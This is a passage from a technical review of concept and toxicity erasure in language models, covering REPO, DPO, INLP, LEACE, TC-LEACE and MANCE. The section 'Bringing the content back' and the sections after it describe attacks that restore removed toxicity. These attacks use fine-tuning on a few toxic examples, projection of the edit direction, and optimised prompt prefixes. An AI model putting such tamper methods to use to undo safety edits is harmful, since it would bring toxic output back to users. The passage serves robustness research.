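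Sepahvand and colleagues also attacked the representation with a nearest-neighbours classifier to tell forgotten images from test images. Of the methods they compared, SURE brought the attack's accuracy closest to its accuracy on the retrained classifier's representation. They didn't test whether further training would restore information about the forgotten images.

In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026), Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues extend the idea to language models. Their method, REPO, uses 24,576 prompts, each with one toxic and one non-toxic continuation. The adversary is a network with one hidden layer of 16 units. It looks at one token's representation at a time, in the model's last block, and predicts whether the token comes from a toxic or a non-toxic text. If $L_{\text{adv}}$ is its average log loss, the language model minimises

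$$\alpha L_{\text{retain}} - (1 - \alpha) L_{\text{adv}},$$

again through a gradient reversal layer. $L_{\text{retain}}$ is the KL divergence between the original model's next-token predictions and the edited model's, averaged over non-toxic text. It keeps the model from defeating the adversary by giving every token the same representation.

The model predicts the next token directly from the last block's output. If a toxic continuation had the same representation there as its non-toxic counterpart, the model would continue both in the same way. The adversary imposes a weaker condition, because it only compares the two collections of tokens and doesn't match each toxic text to its counterpart.

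Training against a stronger adversary reduced toxicity more. On RealToxicityPrompts, a set of prompts that tend to provoke toxic answers, GPT-2 Small had an average toxicity score of 0.512. Training against a linear adversary lowered the score to 0.240, and training against a two-layer adversary lowered it to 0.191, with almost no change in how well the model predicted ordinary text. Both adversaries were trained by gradient steps, so the difference probably reflects a class gap in the linear adversary.

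An objective modelled on SURE reached only 0.375 and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, so adversarial training alone doesn't explain REPO's result. The KL term and the token-by-token adversary probably matter too.

### Bringing the content back

Sepahvand and colleagues then tried to restore the toxicity in four ways. They fine-tuned the edited model for three epochs on ten toxic examples, or on a larger number of non-toxic ones. They also computed the average change editing had made to each block's representations of toxic text, and projected out this direction while the model ran. Finally, they searched for a prompt prefix that pushed the edited model's representations towards the original model's.

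The table compares REPO with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the model to give non-toxic continuations a higher probability than toxic ones and has no adversary. All scores are average toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts.

| | GPT-2 Medium, REPO | GPT-2 Medium, DPO | Gemma 2B, REPO | Gemma 2B, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.486 | 0.486 |
| After editing | 0.206 | 0.224 | 0.215 | 0.244 |
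| Training on ten toxic examples | 0.294 | 0.357 | 0.257 | 0.304 |
| Training on non-toxic examples | 0.207 | 0.237 | 0.216 | 0.304 |
| Projecting out the change | 0.308 | 0.315 | 0.217 | 0.248 |
| Optimised prefix | 0.208 | 0.660 | 0.217 | 0.269 |

REPO has the lowest toxicity in every row, but the removal isn't permanent. Ten examples restored 29% of the toxicity that REPO had removed from GPT-2 Medium, compared with 46% for DPO. In Gemma, they restored 15% for REPO and 25% for DPO. In GPT-2 Medium, projecting out the change restored about a third of the removed toxicity for both methods.

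An attack with ten examples is also very small. Someone with the weights can use thousands, but the paper's tests on GPT-2 Small used at most 50 toxic examples.

All these scores come from an automatic rating of the model's output. Sepahvand and colleagues don't report how well a fresh attacker can distinguish toxic from non-toxic text using the edited model's representations, so their results can't be compared directly with the attacker accuracies in earlier experiments. The adversary had access only to the last block, and REPO changed mainly the later layers. Earlier layers may well still separate the two kinds of text, which would help explain why toxicity returns so quickly.

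Information that an attacker fails to recover from a representation may still be easy to restore through further training. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a BERT model whose accuracy after scrubbing was 53.4% on the targeted material and 96.3% on other material. Further training restored the targeted material in about 252 updates, while a randomly initialised model needed more than 1,000 to learn it. The comparison is a little unfair, because the random model was also much less accurate on the other material (34.1%). Still, the scrubbed weights evidently kept much that helped with relearning.

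REPO changes the weights more than DPO does, and Sepahvand and colleagues cite evidence that larger changes are associated with more resistance to relearning. But the size of the change can't explain this resistance by itself, because weights can change a lot without affecting what the model computes. For example, an attention score is the product of a "query" and a "key", so doubling all the queries and halving all the keys leaves every score the same.

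Other recent papers look for the cause in particular parts of the model. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) points to the token embeddings, which most erasure methods leave unchanged. These are the lists of numbers the model looks up for each token before the first layer. *RepSelect* attributes the problem to methods altering representations that the unwanted material shares with everything else.

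### When the probe uses the wrong features

Scrubbing and adversarial training both use a predictor of the attribute to determine what to remove. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) shows that this predictor, called a probe, may rely on features that belong to the task.

Suppose a representation has two numbers, one for profession and one for gender. The profession number is 1 or −1, and the gender number is positive for men and negative for women.

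| Group | Share of group | Profession | Gender | Sum | Profession minus gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Men | 20% | −1 | 3 | 2 | −4 |
| Women | 80% | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Women | 20% | 1 | −3 | −2 | 4 |

The gender number alone identifies everyone's gender, so a probe doesn't need the profession number. But a support vector machine chooses the boundary furthest from the nearest person. That distance is 1 with the gender number alone and 1.41 with the sum of both numbers, so the probe uses the sum.

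INLP (Iterative Nullspace Projection) trains a linear probe, removes the direction the probe uses, and repeats. Here the first round leaves only the difference in the last column. Four fifths of the people now have a 0, so their profession is lost, but the remaining fifth still reveal their gender. The next round removes this direction too and leaves nothing.

Kumar and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the task feature also separates the people nearest the probe's boundary. They tested INLP on RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, with task classifiers trained on data in which the attribute never varied. These classifiers could not have been using the attribute, so removing it should not have lowered their accuracy. But when the task was detecting contradictions between sentences, and the attribute was the presence of words such as "never", accuracy fell to chance at every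 level of correlation above zero. They kept the task classifier fixed, so some features may have remained in the representation in a form it could not use.

For adversarial training, they prove that an encoder that uses the attribute can be preferable to one that doesn't, because it can separate the task's classes by a wider margin while holding the adversary to the same accuracy. Their experiments tested cases where the usual correlation between task and attribute fails, since a model that relies on the attribute does badly there. Adversarial training reduced this reliance on the contradiction task but did not eliminate it. It made little difference on two sets of tweets where the attribute was the author's gender or race. When they started with a classifier that did not use the attribute on the contradiction task, adversarial training made it start using the attribute.

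Solving the probe exactly would not prevent this, because the slanted boundary in the example is already the exact solution, and better optimisation only brings a probe closer to it. A different criterion for choosing the direction can help.

LEACE uses the difference between the groups' averages. In the example, men average 0.6 for profession and 1.4 for gender, and women have the opposite values. After LEACE removes this direction, the surviving information is

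$$1.4 \times \text{profession} - 0.6 \times \text{gender}.$$

This value is 0.8 or −3.2 for men and −0.8 or 3.2 for women. Its sign still shows each person's profession, and both groups average zero. But among people whose profession is 1, men have 0.8 and women have 3.2, so anyone who knows a person's profession can tell their gender from the value.

This is the linear version of the unavoidable leakage that *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes for correlated tasks and attributes. An eraser that equalises the groups' overall averages can avoid this leakage only by removing all the linear information about the task. The paper's alternative, TC-LEACE, equalises the groups' averages within each task class instead. In the example, men and women with the same profession differ only in the gender number, so TC-LEACE removes that number and keeps profession. An attacker can still guess gender from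 profession with 80% accuracy.

The paper tested this on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute was the presence of a chest tube. TC-LEACE recovered most of the accuracy that a linear classifier lost under LEACE, and it leaked about as much information about the tube within each diagnosis as LEACE did. Like LEACE, it uses a closed formula, so the improvement comes from changing what the formula removes.

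### Comparisons on the same language model

In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) come closest to comparing closed-form and learned removal on the same language models. They erased gender, sycophancy or safety from the middle-layer representations of 13 models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. Their own method repeatedly trains a neural-network probe and moves each representation against the probe's gradient, but only in directions in which nearby natural representations vary.

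A new neural network was then trained to recover the attribute. The table shows how far its average accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the majority class, when each method was allowed to lower accuracy on a related task by at most five points.

| Method | How it finds what to remove | Remaining leakage |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | Formula | 18.6 points |
| LEACE and covariance matching | Formula | 8.9 points |
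| INLP | Linear probes, trained repeatedly | 13.7 points |
| IGBP | Neural-network probes, trained repeatedly | 9.4 points |
| MANCE | Neural-network probes, trained repeatedly | 1.8 points |
| LEACE, then MANCE | Both | 0.7 points |

LEACE leaks the most, which is unsurprising because it is a linear method and the attacker was nonlinear. INLP is also linear but leaks less, probably because it removes many more dimensions. In the BERT experiment in *LEACE*, INLP removed 360 dimensions and LEACE removed 17.

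The result is a poor test of the solver, because the methods also differ in the class of functions they use and in how they edit. The restriction on directions matters a great deal. Without it, a version that began with LEACE and covariance matching and used the same kind of probe still leaked 10.0 points. Avitan and colleagues also chose each iterative method's best step by its leakage on the test data, which favours those methods over the one-step formulas.

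*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* reports a similar result from a smaller comparison. On one set of text embeddings, attackers recovered the attribute with 88.0% accuracy before erasure, 84.5% after LEACE, and only 53.7% after either FaRM or KRaM, two erasers trained by gradient steps. Task accuracy was about two points lower with the trained erasers.

Both comparisons edit representations after the model has computed them and don't measure what later layers or further training could restore. A brief search of work up to late 2026 found no experiment that compares training the same language model against a learned adversary with training it against an exactly solved one. A natural first experiment would replace REPO's linear adversary with a logistic regression solved to its optimum for each batch, leaving the language model, data and relearning attacks unchanged.
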